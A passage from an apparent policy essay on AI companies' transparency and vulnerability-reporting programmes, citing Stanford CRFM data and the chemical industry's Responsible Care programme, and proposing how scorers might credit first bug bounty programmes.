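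But the progress wasn't secure. According to Stanford CRFM, 74 per cent of the companies that the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, but only 30 per cent did in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy. Of the six companies with scores for all three years, Meta and OpenAI were the two most transparent in 2023 and the two least transparent in 2025. Under Responsible Care, chemical companies had 16 years to build on a weak programme, and even compulsory certification then had no measurable effect on their emissions. A first programme may also weaken the pressure for a better one, because the company can point to it when critics ask for more.

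Scorers could test whether a first programme builds capacity by recording when each programme began and what the company has added since. If it does, later records should show a wider scope, published repair times or an outside check. Archived programme pages and the bounty platforms' change logs already contain many of the dates. A company that opened a bounty last year deserves more patience than one whose rules have stayed the same for five years.

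A first programme is also more informative in some parts of the industry than in others. Among companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms, 68 per cent had no reporting channel, so a company that opens one has done something most of its competitors haven't. A scorer could reasonably give that company credit for the channel alone, while expecting a leading model developer to show what it has done with the reports it receives.
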